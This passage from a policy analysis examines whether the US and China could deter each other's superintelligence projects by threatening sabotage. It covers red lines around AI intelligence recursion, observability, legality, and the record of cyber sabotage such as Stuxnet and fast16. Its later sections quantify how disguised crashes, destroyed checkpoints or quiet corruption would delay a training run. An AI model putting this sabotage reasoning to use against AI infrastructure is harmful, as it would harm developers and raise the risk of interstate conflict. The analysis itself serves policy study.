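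A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) likewise treats nuclear deterrence as the most important element of the race. In its account, the winner will not rule the world if AGI leaves deterrence intact, but states will take large risks to keep their ability to launch a nuclear strike if AGI threatens deterrence. The motive for the more dangerous kinds of sabotage would therefore depend on a forecast about weapons that do not exist yet.

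Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, argues that governments will act on their own forecasts, whether or not these are correct. Even if a disarming first strike is technically impossible, a government that feared one could still attack to prevent it. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a state might feel compelled to strike first if it believed a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear deterrent.

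Beijing's forecast is hard to judge from outside. Delaney estimates about a 70 percent chance that China will expect to be almost totally disempowered if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He also notes that influential people in China seem more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. One reader of his review thought 70 percent was too high, arguing that senior party officials would find the idea outlandish and that Chinese technology executives could always assure them that the country was only slightly behind.

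*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of AI priorities. But it says AGI does not guide China's AI community the way it guides Silicon Valley, and may never do so. The report also questions whether building AGI first would automatically bring dominance. A state would have to turn AGI into wealth, military power or influence by using it for particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives, and might not always succeed.

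Wildeford and Delaney, and separately Abecassis, have suggested that governments might not recognize the danger in time. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and military hackers need little persuading, because their job is to spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when the stakes are low. Many American security analysts already know the arguments about superintelligence, and Hendrycks and Khoja think it safest to assume that Chinese analysts do too.

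This reply works better for the lower rungs of the ladder than for the upper ones. An agency can break into a rival's network as part of its ordinary work, even if its government hasn't decided that superintelligence threatens the country's survival. A leader would need to be much more certain of that threat before ordering a missile strike on New Carlisle.

### Does each side know that the other is willing?

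Mowshowitz argues that MAIM requires common knowledge. Each major power has to believe that at least one other takes superintelligence seriously. It also has to expect that power to try to stop it, and the attempt to either succeed or lead to total war. Without these beliefs, he says, there is no more deterrence than between nuclear powers that doubt each other's willingness to retaliate.

States have some historical reason to doubt that their rivals would carry out a threat of sabotage. Mowshowitz points to North Korea, which built nuclear weapons after correctly betting that nobody would go far enough to stop it. A dangerous AI project is also much harder to recognize than a nuclear weapon, so a government that wanted to avoid a confrontation could more easily ignore it.

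Another problem, according to Wildeford and Delaney, is that the target can deter the saboteur. They say that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open the option of a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China's leaders took that seriously, they might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. A missile strike on an American datacenter would be even more dangerous for them than a cyberattack.

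Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same American threat to support MAIM. US generals have suggested that they would answer a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, without saying how severe the attack would have to be. No rival has brought down the US power grid with a cyberattack, and Hendrycks and Khoja take this as a sign that deterrence can work without precise red lines. But if the threat does protect the grid, it presumably also discourages China from sabotaging a large datacenter's power supply, which would make Chinese threats against American AI less credible.

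Governments also treat training a large model as normal and firing missiles at datacenters as an outrage, and Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM could not hold until that changed. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to change. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930, and they think governments will come to accept sabotage as self-defense once they see a bid for superintelligence as a bid for total power. They may be right, but a prediction about how governments will come to think doesn't show that they are already deterred.

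Delaney attached probabilities to the whole argument in December 2025. His version assumes that the United States leads and China is the saboteur, although he thinks similar reasoning could apply to other pairs of rivals. He gives three estimates, each of which assumes that the steps before it have happened:

| Step | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to be almost powerless if the United States alone has superintelligence | 70% |
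| China's attacks delay American AI development by at least six months | 60% |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The result is sensitive to small disagreements. Lowering each estimate by ten percentage points brings it down to 15 percent, and raising each by ten points brings it up to about 39 percent. The result is also a forecast, so someone who agreed with every number could still think that neither state deters the other today.

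The likelihood of sabotage also depends heavily on its severity. One of Delaney's readers thought it about 95 percent likely that China would turn to milder measures such as cyberattacks, but only about 20 percent likely that it would launch direct strikes. The reader thought China's established habit of keeping up with the United States would be enough to make it try to steal from or weaken American projects, even if it did not fear losing its sovereignty.

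Some people have publicly called for American planning for such a crisis. *Superpowers and AGI* recommends that policymakers run a scenario exercise on preventing a Chinese breakthrough, to work out when and how Washington might intervene. It also recommends that Washington get better at tracking China's progress and prepare to steal or reverse engineer the technology if China gets it first. At an online event, Stokes, a former White House official, said that agencies including the Department of Defense and the National Security Agency should start working out what intelligence would justify extreme measures. According to a *South China Morning Post* story, these could include military strikes on Chinese datacenters.

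These proposals come from a think tank and do not commit the US government to anything. Such an exercise would be less urgent if Washington already had a settled plan for stopping a Chinese breakthrough, though a secret plan might exist without Stokes knowing of it. The report also recommends diplomatic channels with China for discussing AGI. According to the report, rivalry and the need for coordination will both persist, and policymakers should manage the tension between them.

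*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on earlier RAND exercises about the day after AGI appears, which give some idea of how American officials might respond under pressure. Participants who thought that the first state to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have required the US government to bypass its usual procedures. Recommendations also depended on how much time participants thought they had. If officials are this divided about what AGI means, a rival would struggle to predict their response.

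### Has the threat changed what states do?

If the threat of sabotage were working, some government would probably be holding back a project, or running it more slowly or openly, for fear of attack. But the visible trend in 2025 and 2026 has been toward larger datacenters. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance," which is close to the ambition that MAIM is supposed to discourage.

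The thesis is compatible with continued racing, because MAIM is meant to deter a bid for dominance, and Hendrycks and Khoja's main example of such a bid is an intelligence recursion. Two countries could build datacenters as fast as their power grids allowed and still be afraid to start a recursion. Showing that deterrence is working would require finding a state that was able and inclined to start one but decided against it because of its rival. A state could also decide against it for fear of losing control of the AI, and outsiders might be unable to tell which reason it had. Delaney suggests that an American government that gave in to Chinese threats might say it was slowing down over its own safety concerns.

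In April 2025, Abecassis asked why the world was not already seeing threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress, beyond export controls. Sabotage may have happened without becoming public. A developer may mistake it for an ordinary fault, or may discover an attack and keep quiet so that the attacker does not learn what the developer knows. The lack of public incidents is therefore weak evidence that nothing has happened.

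An attack that nobody discovers cannot deter anyone, because it gives the victim no new reason for restraint, even if it shows that the attacker was capable and willing. For the threat to work in secret, the victim would have to detect the sabotage and guess its purpose, or the two governments would have to exchange private warnings. Either could happen without leaving a public trace.

Export controls are easier to observe. The United States has openly limited China's access to advanced AI chips for several years, which shows that it is prepared to slow Chinese AI by economic means. Chinese companies have responded in part by using domestic chips, as Huawei does at Horinger, so the controls have encouraged self-sufficiency more than restraint.

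The threat of sabotage could have a similar effect, because a government that takes it seriously can respond by making sabotage harder. Mueller divides the ways of averting an attack on an AGI project into protecting the project, threatening to retaliate and reassuring the potential attacker. Only reassurance would bring the restraint that supporters of MAIM want. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States could choose the other two, by hardening its datacenters, hiding its progress and committing itself in advance to massive retaliation. They call this risky but do not think it obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines, and it would leave open the possibility of an American victory. The AI Action Plan took a step in this direction by calling for military and intelligence datacenters secure enough to resist the most capable state attackers.

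Hendrycks and Khoja make a more modest claim about the present than the original paper does. They say many objections to MAIM are really objections to a race for superintelligence, which would tempt states to attack each other even if no one had proposed MAIM. They call this default "unstructured preemption" and want states to turn it into more stable deterrence through clearer escalation ladders, talks about red lines and ways to verify what each side is doing. Their account fits the evidence better than the claim that states already deter each other. The United States and China probably have some ability to disrupt each other's AI projects, and may later have a strong reason to use it, but neither can yet be confident about what would lead the other to attack.

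## What would have to happen before sabotaging a rival's AI project was justified?

A threat of sabotage can restrain a rival only if the rival has some idea of what would provoke it. A red line is an act or threshold that a state says, or implies, would lead it to intervene. In nuclear deterrence, the red line is the launch of an attack, which Wildeford and Delaney point out is unmistakable and visible in time to respond. AI development has no such event. A company gradually buys more chips, trains better models and gives them more of the work, and a foreign government has to decide when this becomes intolerable.

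### Four tests for a red line

MIRI's David Abecassis sets three requirements for a red line. A state must be unable to do the forbidden thing without crossing it, and its rival must be able both to monitor the line and to communicate it clearly. For AI projects, these suggest four practical tests:

- The rival can see when a state crosses the line.
- The line comes early enough for the rival to act.
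- A state cannot creep up to the line in small steps.
- The line leaves ordinary AI services alone.

The test about small steps guards against what strategists call salami slicing, in which a state makes a series of small moves, none serious enough to justify an attack, until it has everything it wanted. The test about ordinary services protects chatbots and business software. It also makes the threat of sabotage more effective, because a state that can keep its commercial AI has more to lose by doing something that would justify an attack.

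### Five candidates

The table applies the tests to five possible red lines. The ratings are rough judgments, and the reasons for them follow.

| Possible red line | Can the rival see it? | Early enough? | Hard to approach by small steps? | Spares ordinary services? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence recursion | Poorly | Disputed | No | Yes |
| Training run above a compute limit | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly |
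| Measured dangerous capability | Poorly before release | Often not | No | Partly |
| Refusal of inspection | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Heavy fortification | Mostly | Yes | No | No |

MAIM's supporters prefer to draw the line at intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from today's research, in which AI assists people. The line matches the danger well and would let both countries keep selling AI products. But Abecassis expects AI's contribution to research to grow smoothly, so there may be no particular day when AI goes from assisting people to working autonomously. He also thinks a recursion is about the last point at which a rival could still react.

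A limit on training compute would come earlier and is easier to express as a number. Suppose Washington and Beijing treated any training run above 10²⁶ arithmetic operations as a threat. (A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report runs above that size.) An H100 chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If Horinger, with the equivalent of about 81,000 of them, ran at 40 percent of full speed, it could pass the limit in about five weeks. American analysts could estimate this from satellite images, but the images would not show whether Huawei had spent those weeks on one training run, on fifty smaller ones or on answering customers' questions.

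A compute limit also becomes less meaningful as developers learn to do more with fewer chips, and a large commercial model could cross it without threatening anyone. Abecassis still prefers an early threshold. He suggests restricting the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in datacenters, which a rival could monitor in practice. States would have to forgo some benefits of advanced AI, because such a threshold would stop its development and not just its most dangerous uses.

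Governments could instead base the threshold on what a model can do. Abecassis notes that an appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy* describes several "critical capabilities," including highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Even developers would have trouble telling when they were about to cross such a threshold. They cannot predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, for example, and a model they train to write better code will probably also be better at AI research. A finished model can gain abilities when developers give it more training or software that lets it act as an agent. A foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance. It could test a model after its release, but by then the developer would have had the model for some time.

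Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because the threat depends on a red line that states cannot monitor without inspections. A state could avoid this problem by making refusal of inspections the red line, since refusal is much easier to observe, but it would then be threatening to attack projects that might be harmless. A company may turn inspectors away simply to protect its trade secrets. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because they took its record of obstructing weapons inspectors as evidence of hidden weapons, but they found no stockpiles.

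Heavy fortification has a similar problem. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state that hardens its AI projects while rejecting transparency and negotiation would give its rivals ample confirmation of belligerent intentions. Mazarr, by contrast, wants the United States to conceal, disperse and harden parts of its AI infrastructure so that nobody is tempted to attack. Beijing could interpret the same fortifications as preparation for aggression or as defense. MAIM also requires some protection. Barnett and Scher (2025) point out in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that security has to be strong enough to stop advanced AI from spreading to non-state groups, but weak enough for rival states to monitor and sabotage each other's projects.

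Since no single line passes every test, a government might use several in order. An unusually large training run could prompt a request for inspection, and a refusal could prompt sanctions or more spying. Sabotage would wait for good evidence of a recursion, which the government would still have to recognize from outside. Crossing the lines that are easy to see would then bring only mild responses, and sabotage would be reserved for the line that best matches the danger.

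### What can a rival see?

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either country can watch the other's AI projects well enough for MAIM to work. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that counting chips and datacenters is a poor way to measure progress, because better algorithms, model designs and uses of data can matter as much. His example is R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025 after developing it with much less money and infrastructure than leading American models required. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations professed surprise. DeepSeek had published the underlying model and the cost of its final training run the month before, so secrecy was not the main reason for their surprise.

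Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also draws a comparison with the Cold War, when Washington could detect a secret Soviet nuclear test much more easily than a state can now gauge a rival's progress in AI. Within days of the 1949 Soviet test, an American aircraft collected radioactive debris from it, but an AI system that starts designing its successor releases no such debris.

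Satellites can show whether a datacenter's cooling equipment is running. Its electricity use would better indicate how hard the chips are working, and might help analysts tell a long training run from a service whose traffic varies with the time of day. Neither would reveal much about a recursion. It would consist largely of AI agents writing code and running experiments, so its power use would probably resemble a mixture of chatbot traffic and ordinary research.

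Spies could find better evidence in a company's internal messages, its records of what each AI agent is doing and its rules about which work people must check. But a spy who can read these can probably steal research secrets too. Arnold warns that the victim may not be able to tell whether the intruder is monitoring its progress or trying to overtake it, so espionage meant to keep the peace could make the rivalry worse. A state could also plant false information to make itself look further behind than it is.

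Arnold counts at least a dozen American companies developing frontier models, some at several locations, but thinks China has easier access to its rival's projects than the United States does because security at these companies is so lax. Leading Chinese developers work closely with a government that faces few limits on domestic surveillance. Many of them publish some of their models, which helps American analysts, but only with those models.

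If the host cooperated, inspectors could learn more than spies by counting chips, comparing records with what the machines were doing and questioning staff. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest ways to verify where chips are and to use AI in datacenter inspections, and say early work on such methods is promising. But even with full access, an inspector would have to decide whether the researchers were still directing the work or just approving whatever the agents proposed.

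Arnold worries that American intelligence might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was racing toward superintelligence, or might miss a new model design that put China ahead. A calculation with invented numbers shows why the fear of missing a real threat can lead a government to attack a harmless project.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that China has secretly started a recursion. American intelligence would detect a real one 90 percent of the time, but if there were none, it would still raise a false alarm 10 percent of the time. The probability that an alarm is genuine is

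(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.32.

About two alarms in three would be false, but Washington might reasonably attack anyway. If ignoring a real recursion would be nine times as bad as attacking a harmless project, attacking is the better choice whenever the alarm has more than a 10 percent chance of being genuine. Reducing the false alarm rate to 1 percent would raise the probability that an alarm is genuine to about 83 percent. So a state that is not attempting a recursion has a selfish reason to let its rival inspect its project, because better information makes a mistaken attack less likely.

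Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they attribute the danger to the race to build superintelligence, not to MAIM. Still, a state that plans to sabotage recursions depends more on recognizing them than a state that relies on resilience. Barnett and Scher, who prefer an internationally agreed halt, say that a standoff based on sabotage stays stable only if states can see a great deal of each other's projects. They think visibility is probably high now because frontier training takes many thousands of chips, but that this could change.

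### How much warning would there be?

A state that can recognize a recursion still needs time to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja say Abecassis believes a recursion could take only days to weeks, which would make the red line useless. He gives no such figure in his essay, but writes that others find it plausible that a recursion could move too quickly for a rival to identify it and respond. For the worst case, Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a "fast takeoff" to superintelligence that takes minutes, hours or days.

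Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they consider plenty of time to disrupt it. That depends on how quickly a government can act. Suppose that American intelligence needs two months to notice a Chinese recursion, the president needs another month to confirm it and decide, and the sabotage takes two weeks. A recursion lasting a year would leave more than eight months to spare, while one lasting three weeks would end before American intelligence noticed it. The deadline may also come well before superintelligence, because sabotage would achieve little once the developer had moved its best model and research to safer sites.

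Delaney thinks a recursion lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice an American breakout. A much faster one might take China by surprise. If it were much slower, the United States might never get far enough ahead to threaten China, which would then have less reason to attack.

Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge slowly, through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. Even then, people would need years to test scientific discoveries and manufacture new products. If he is right, governments will have plenty of time but no obvious moment to act. He and his RAND colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," created by each side watching the other with near-paranoid intensity.

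Nobody has observed a recursion, so all of these views are forecasts, and a cautious government would want a red line that works even if the pessimists are right. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line, inspections could help states enforce earlier ones. Their position is close to that of Abecassis, who also wants earlier lines, but they disagree about whether the threat of sabotage could persuade anyone to accept the inspections.

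### Is it better to leave the line vague?

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line announced in advance. They note that laws often use vague words such as "reasonable," and people still obey them. They consider tax law, which avoids such words, unusually fragile. Delaney gives the example of Russia, which does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down. Russia would probably behave more aggressively if it knew that none ever would.

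A vague threshold for sabotage helps deter salami slicing. If Washington announced that it would tolerate any training run up to 10²⁶ operations, Chinese developers could safely plan one just below the limit. If they had to guess the limit, they might stop much earlier.

In most successful cases, however, only the response is vague. The United States does not say whether it would fight for Taiwan, but everyone would recognize a Chinese invasion. Radar can usually show whether an aircraft has entered another country's airspace. With AI, a government may be unsure both how its rival would respond and whether its own research has gone far enough to provoke a response. The legal comparison has a similar weakness. A court can decide what is reasonable when two people disagree, but no court would rule on an American recursion before China sabotaged it.

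Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some lines, such as "AGI", are too vague to be useful. They want governments to start with an approximate line and clarify it through regular talks. If talks fail, early acts of sabotage would show a state that it had gone too far. But if that state did not know who had attacked it, or why, it might just hide its research.

A government can also write a detailed, mostly classified policy for its own officials and publish a shorter, deliberately less specific version for its adversaries, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends for the United States. The recommended policy is meant to deter theft and attacks against American AI, which are easier to define than a dangerous research project. A secret policy could still help with red lines by forcing officials to agree, before a crisis began, on what evidence they would need. But it would do little to reassure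 a rival that wanted to know which projects were safe from sabotage.

### Did anyone cross the line in September 2026?

In September 2026, American companies published enough about their use of AI to test the recursion line. Anthropic reported that its Claude models had led 26 percent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. On September 6, OpenAI claimed to have an "automated research intern," a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

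Neither claim describes a recursion as Hendrycks and Khoja define it, because people still directed or supervised the research. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that people decide what needs doing and agents do limited parts of it, often in parallel. OpenAI's headline figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work the company gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

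The effect on research speed was also modest compared with the tenfold acceleration that Hendrycks and colleagues fear. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that Claude wrote a large majority of the code the company added to its products. This made research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not yet believe it was twice as fast as it would have been without AI.

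If Chinese intelligence officers had wanted to check this themselves, satellite images of New Carlisle would not have helped, because the site would have looked much the same whether Claude led 1 percent of Anthropic's research or 26 percent. Testing the public models would not have settled the question either. Anthropic acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring that requires direct evidence from inside the companies. Without spies or inspectors, China would have had to rely mainly on what the companies chose to publish.

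Those figures would be a poor basis for an attack. A company might exaggerate its progress to impress investors, or understate it to avoid regulation. Two honest companies could also define "leading" research differently and report very different numbers. Anthropic's ratings may be accurate, but a government considering sabotage would need records it could check and a definition both countries used.

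The trend could still worry Beijing. If the share of work that Claude leads kept rising by about 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100 percent in early 2028. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March of that year. Two measurements are too few to support a forecast of Claude's share, and the remaining work may be harder to automate. Even at 100 percent, people might still be supervising everything Claude did, so Anthropic would not necessarily have started a recursion. But it could then start one by reducing that supervision, which would not require any change outside the building.

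The September figures therefore gave China good reason to ask questions, watch more closely and seek talks about what each country would consider a recursion, but they did not show that an American company had crossed the line.

### When would an attack be legal?

Hendrycks and Khoja call a bid for total dominance an act of war and describe sabotage as self-defense. Their argument is about strategy, and a state could have a strong strategic reason to attack and still break international law.

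The UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other, with an exception for self-defense "if an armed attack occurs." Many governments and lawyers think a state may also use force just before an attack, in anticipatory self-defense. The traditional standard comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster insisted that the need for self-defense be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation." The force must also be proportionate to the threat.

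An attack to stop a danger that is not yet imminent is preventive, and most international lawyers consider it illegal without the approval of the UN Security Council. In 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor and claimed self-defense, arguing that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack.

Destroying a datacenter to stop a recursion would raise much the same problem as Osirak. Foreign governments might fear what *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) calls "trampling", in which the United States uses an overwhelming AI advantage to undermine their countries' survival. China could fear this long before the United States planned any attack. Some governments and lawyers interpret imminence more broadly, asking whether a state is about to lose its last chance to defend itself. That interpretation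 would help China's case if a recursion were about to put American AI out of reach. But China would still need evidence that the United States intended to attack it, and the share of research that Claude leads is not evidence of that.

The method of sabotage matters too. Lawyers usually judge a cyber operation by its effects, so one that wrecked a datacenter's cooling equipment could count as a use of force. One that paused a training run for a day probably would not, although many governments would still consider it a violation of their sovereignty. A brief, reversible halt is therefore easier to defend legally than a missile strike, and a government could risk it on weaker evidence because a mistake would do less harm.

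## Could cyber operations reliably stop or spoil a rival's training run?

A government that wanted to pause a rival's training run without a missile strike would probably use a cyberattack. States have used malware against each other's most sensitive projects for about two decades. In the two cases most relevant to AI, one attack wore out delicate machines and the other falsified long calculations. Both may have delayed the programs they targeted, but no public evidence shows that either attack stopped one.

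### What Stuxnet did to Iran's centrifuges

At Natanz, Iran enriched uranium in centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin fast enough to separate out the kind of uranium that reactors and bombs need. Iran used an outdated design that often broke. It coped by building centrifuges faster than they failed and by isolating each broken one while the rest kept spinning. The United States and Israel created the computer worm Stuxnet to make more of the centrifuges break.

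The operation took about two years to prepare. According to Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the attackers registered internet domains for communicating with the malware in November 2005 and ran a test in the United States in early 2006. President George W. Bush saw the results and authorized the operation. In the fall of 2007, a Dutch agent secretly installed the malware on machines in Iran.

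In *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, worked out the aims of the Stuxnet attackers from their code. The first version raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges while showing operators recorded readings from normal operation. It could have destroyed hundreds of machines at once, but Iranian engineers would then have found the cause fairly easily. Langner concludes that the attackers preferred to shorten the machines' lives and make the engineers doubt their own competence. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) notes that this version could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough to make the operator suspicious. A second version, from 2009, changed the centrifuges' speed and was simpler and easier to notice.

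The best evidence of Stuxnet's damage comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors regularly reported how many centrifuges Iran had installed and how many were enriching uranium. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) uses these reports to estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Officials close to the IAEA said that up to 10 percent could fail in a normal year, so Iran seems to have lost more centrifuges in a few months than it would normally lose in a year.

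Yet Iran's output of enriched uranium rose significantly between November 2009 and February 2010 and stayed higher in the following months. Natanz was still producing far less than its designers had intended, so it might have produced more without the malware. Albright and colleagues thought Stuxnet could explain the losses but could not prove it. They had not confirmed, for instance, that the plant used the motor-control equipment that the malware looked for. Langner adds that outsiders don't know how many of the plant's controllers Stuxnet infected.

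Stuxnet went undetected for about three years. In 2010 it spread beyond Natanz and crashed some of the computers it reached, and VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, found it. A popular account blames a programming error for the escape, but Langner thinks contractors more likely carried the malware to their other clients on infected laptops. Stuxnet eventually reached about 100,000 computers worldwide.

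The attackers also had no way to stop the malware. Langner found nothing in the code that could disable it on controllers it had already infected, and in August 2010 Iran blocked the connection the attackers had used to monitor and update it. This would be a serious flaw in a weapon meant for deterrence, because a state that sabotages a rival's AI project to win a concession has to be able to stop once it gets one.

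### How much time did Stuxnet buy?

Langner estimates that Stuxnet set Iran's nuclear program back by two years. He doubts that destroying every working centrifuge at once would have delayed it any longer, because in the summer of 2010 Iran had about 4,000 in operation and another 5,000 in storage. Pakistan lost 4,000 centrifuges in an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb.

Others think the delay was smaller. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive. She argues that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and may even have benefited Tehran on balance. Albright and colleagues took a middle position, that the attackers failed if they wanted to destroy all the centrifuges but may have succeeded for a while if they wanted to break a limited number and stay hidden.

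The plant's output can't settle the dispute, because it doesn't show how much uranium Iran would have enriched without Stuxnet. But even Langner's estimate gives a state limited reason to think a similar attack could stop a training run. The attackers spent two years preparing and about three more damaging centrifuges a few at a time, while a training run may be over in three months.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), the political scientist Jon Lindsay challenged a common belief that cyberweapons favor weak states and attackers. He argued that Stuxnet was so complex that it mainly suited a strong state, and that it added only marginally to that state's power. Langner disagrees about the resources required and thinks others could mount similar attacks without government backing. The United States and China both have large cyber forces, so the modest effect matters more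 for them than the resources required.

### An older attempt to falsify calculations

*fast16* (April 2026), a report by the security company SentinelOne, describes malware from 2005 that left machines intact but spoiled their results by introducing small, systematic errors into programs for high-precision engineering and physics calculations. The researchers could not identify all the programs it targeted or say exactly what the attackers wanted.

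Researchers at Symantec, another security company, then worked out much of fast16's purpose. As Zetter Zero Day reports, they found that it acted only when engineers were simulating certain high-explosive detonations, of the kind used to compress the uranium core of a nuclear weapon. It made the pressure in the core look too low, so a working design would appear to fail. David Albright, the physicist who had studied the losses at Natanz, believes the target was Iran's nuclear weapons program, although he can't exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. He thinks engineers probably wouldn't have noticed changes of 1 to 5 percent.

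Albright says the malware could have been very disruptive, wasting time and money and lowering morale, but nobody has published evidence of how long it delayed the engineers or whether they ever found it.

The case also shows how much attackers need to know. fast16 supported eight to ten versions of one simulation program, and the malware's developers seem to have added support for them over time, out of order. The Symantec researchers suspect that the engineers kept changing versions in the hope of better results, and that the attackers received intelligence about each change. According to SentinelOne, the engineers could have exposed the sabotage by checking their calculations on a separate system. The attackers reduced this risk by making the malware spread, so that other computers on the same network would give the same wrong answers.

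### How a training run differs from a centrifuge hall

A training run resembles both of these targets because it involves long calculations on a hall full of expensive machines. But it is easier to resume after a failure, and attackers have less time to study it.

| | Centrifuge hall at Natanz | AI training run |
|---|---|---|
| Time in operation | Years, with much the same equipment | Weeks or months, with software that changes often |
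| Loss from a sudden failure | Broken machines | Work done since the last saved copy |
| Reserves | About 5,000 spare centrifuges in 2010 | Spare chips, and often other datacenters |
| Signs of sabotage | Vibration, breakage and lower output | Frequent crashes, odd test results and calculations that don't match |

Langner thinks that even a small change to the layout at Natanz could have made the first version of Stuxnet useless, and Iran did later change how it grouped its centrifuges. AI developers revise their software far more often, so hackers who started work when a run began would probably be too late. They would need to have already broken into the datacenter's equipment or the developer's tools, since these stay in use from one run to the next.

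A training run is more fragile than a centrifuge plant in one respect. Its chips work in step, so a single faulty one can halt thousands, whereas the other centrifuges kept working when one failed.

### What does a crash cost?

Developers are used to such failures. After a crash, they replace or bypass the faulty part and restart from the latest checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training.

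According to Meta's 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, training on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips stopped 466 times in 54 days. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for maintenance and similar work. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours, and most had hardware causes. The chips still spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training, and staff had to intervene heavily only three times.

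Today's clusters are much larger. If chips in a cluster of 100,000 failed as often as Meta's did, the run would stop about every half hour, so a developer could hardly train at that scale without automatic recovery. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models describes hardware failures several times an hour. Google's system kept training with fewer chips, losing tens of seconds each time instead of the ten minutes or more it would have lost waiting for replacement machines. It ran at about 97 percent of normal speed until the missing chips came back.

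A calculation with invented numbers shows how little attackers would gain from one more crash. Suppose that a run should take 90 days, that the developer saves a checkpoint every hour, and that restarting takes another hour. A crash at a random moment destroys half an hour of work on average, so it costs

0.5 + 1 = 1.5 hours,

or about 0.07 percent of the run. To delay the model by 30 days, attackers would have to cause 480 crashes. That is four a day for four months, and the developer would be looking for the cause throughout.

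Attackers could try to disguise sabotage as ordinary failures. If the developer normally loses 10 percent of its training time to faults, and attackers quietly raised that to 20 percent, a 90-day run would take about 101 days. The developer might blame a bad batch of chips, but an 11-day delay would rarely decide a race between two countries.

The length of each outage matters much more than the number of crashes. If attackers damaged something that took two days to repair, such as cooling equipment, each success would delay the run by about 48.5 hours, and 15 of them would add a month. Destroying the checkpoints as well could wipe out weeks of work at once, so developers have good reason to keep copies where an intruder in the datacenter can't reach them.

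A short delay can still be valuable at the right moment. *Red Kraken*, a July 2026 exercise by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, simulated a Chinese quarantine of Taiwan in 2027. Members of two congressional committees played the US side, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played the Chinese side. The agent disrupted West Coast ports for roughly three to five days, which could matter a great deal to a country trying to move troops and munitions across the Pacific.

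The exercise did not involve AI datacenters, and its results depended on its rules, under which each side spread a limited number of tokens over ten targets and won a target by having three more tokens there than its opponent. Still, the same reasoning applies to a training run. Losing five days in the middle of a three-month run would hardly matter, but the delay might help if diplomats needed that time to agree on an inspection before a dangerous model was finished.

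### Why is quiet corruption more damaging and less dependable?

In its last move, the agent in the CSIS exercise stopped trying to disrupt systems directly and targeted the data that people used to make decisions. Someone attacking a training run might do the same, because a developer who doesn't know anything is wrong will continue the run.

Suppose attackers begin altering the calculations on day 20 of a 90-day run and the developer discovers this on day 60. The developer has to return to the checkpoint from day 20, if it still has one, and loses 40 days. That is as much as it would lose from 640 of the crashes in the earlier example. It also has to find the cause before it can safely restart. If it had noticed the problem on day 21, it would have lost only a day.

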